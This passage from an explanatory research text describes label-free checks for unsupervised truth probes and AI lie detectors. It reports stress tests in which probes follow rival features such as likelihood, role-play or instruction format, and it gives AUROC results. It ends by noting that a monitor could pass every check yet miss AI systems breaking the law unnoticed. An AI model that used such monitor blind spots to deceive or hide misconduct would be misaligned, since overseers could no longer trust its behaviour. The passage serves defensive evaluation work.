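Consensus keeps the probes from cancelling one another out, but it also reinforces whatever most of them share, which may be the salient distraction. Weighting by easy labels gives a probe more weight for its truth component, without taking its *k* into account. Ensembles of principal-component probes avoided political leaning on LIAR but not toxicity in the news comments. Rescaling the probes to equal variance made the results worse on the problems with the professor.

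### Checks for someone without the answers

These experiments used golden labels to find the failures. Some of the tests also work without labels, because the truth of a claim doesn't depend on its punctuation, which other claims are in the dataset, or how someone phrases the question.

The first test is to add a competing feature to the data. The tester makes two versions of each item, for example one in which a professor supports the claim and one in which the professor rejects it, and counts how many items get different verdicts. If the verdict changes for 200 of 1,000 items, at least 200 of the 2,000 verdicts are wrong, because both versions of an item have the same right answer. This gives a minimum error rate of 10% without any labels, but no maximum, since a method can be wrong about both versions. CCS fits a probe to the whole dataset, so the tester has to reassign the feature at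 random, fit the probe again, and use a few known answers to settle its sign.

Planted features reveal only the rivals that somebody thought of. A sobering example comes from von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, who tested eight existing probes on chat models. They built three datasets in which the true answer always lacks some feature that usually accompanies truth:

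- In the *likelihood* test, earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, so the model finds the wrong answer more likely.
- In the *character* test, the model plays someone with a false belief, such as that 7 × 6 is 13.
- In the *instruction* test, the user asks for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the choice is between "(13)" and "[11]".

A probe that follows the rival feature scores near 0 on these tests. If the feature were planted at random, the probe would score about 0.5, the same as a probe that detects nothing. However, building the tests requires knowing the right answers.

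The main test used roles such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The probe had to separate the role's false answers from the true ones that the model gives as an ordinary assistant, with both kinds placed after the same role description. The table shows the AUROC on Llama 3.3 70B for three of the existing probes and for a new one by von Klinski and colleagues:

| What the probe learned from | Likelihood | Character | Instruction | Roles |
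|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 | 0.885 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 | 0.328 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 | 0.901 |
| Statements, plus true answers that break an instruction | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.976 |

All eight existing probes failed at least one of the three planted tests. The new probe's perfect scores were expected, because its training data deliberately broke the link between truth and these features. More importantly, the planted tests didn't reliably predict how well a probe would do on the roles. The probe in the third row almost completely reversed the correct ranking on the instruction test but did well on the roles. On another model, Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three planted tests but scored 0.171 on the roles.

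The next check is to vary the class balance. Nobody can set the balance exactly without answers, but a tester can shift it. Pairing each maths problem with the answer to a different problem produces claims that are almost certainly false, and commands typed by a trusted administrator are almost certainly safe. The tester adds different numbers of these items, reruns the method, and counts how many verdicts on the original items change. The same minimum error rate applies.

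However, the added items may be too obvious to resemble the errors or attacks that matter. A good result on maths is also weak evidence of how well the method will do on commands, as the contrast between GSM8K and Ctrl-Z shows. Canavan and colleagues suggest using rough zero-shot labels to rebalance the data, but they point out that a salient distraction could spoil those labels too.

Unanswerable items should look as much as possible like the real ones, or the method may separate them by origin, as CCS did with maths and politics. Leaving a number out of a maths problem works well. For example, suppose Arnel shares out several boxes of pencils, keeping ten pencils and giving eight to each friend. If the problem doesn't mention how many friends he has, nobody can tell whether each box held five pencils. Confident verdicts on such items are a warning that the method may have found the wrong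 concept. Middling scores are only weak reassurance, because the model may notice a missing number and still be confidently wrong about a complete problem.

Trying several wordings of the question is better than relying on one, since Farquhar and colleagues found no principled reason to prefer any particular prompt. It also helps to ask about a likely rival concept, such as political leaning when the intended concept is accuracy. On LIAR, the labels for these two concepts should agree about half the time. If they agree on 90% of the statements, or on 10%, the method is probably sorting by one concept under both prompts. But getting the same labels under every wording proves little, because the method can follow the wrong concept each time. If two wordings give different labels, the difference alone doesn't show which labels are right.

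People can then inspect the items on which wordings, methods or planted versions disagree. They may see a pattern even if they can't judge the individual items, for instance that one method accepts every long solution that another rejects. One reader who replicated ICM had the model explain its labelling every 100 calls. Such explanations can suggest a rival concept to plant next, but they may not describe how the model chose its labels.

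Checking a random sample of items on which all the methods agree also helps, because methods misled by the same distraction will agree even when they are wrong. If people check 100 of these items and find no errors, the error rate is probably below 3%. This estimate applies only to the kinds of item people can check, and it misses mistakes that the checkers share with the method.

A method that had learned to predict what well-informed people believe, like the bad reporter in the diamond problem, could pass all of these checks. Its labels wouldn't depend on punctuation, class balance or phrasing, its confidence on value claims could be suitably low, and the people who inspected its labels would agree with them. It would fail only on claims that people get wrong. Canavan and colleagues give the example of using unsupervised elicitation to catch AI systems that break the law in ways humans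 wouldn't notice. If the method misses such a case, people are unlikely to catch it, and the record looks the same as if the system had behaved well.
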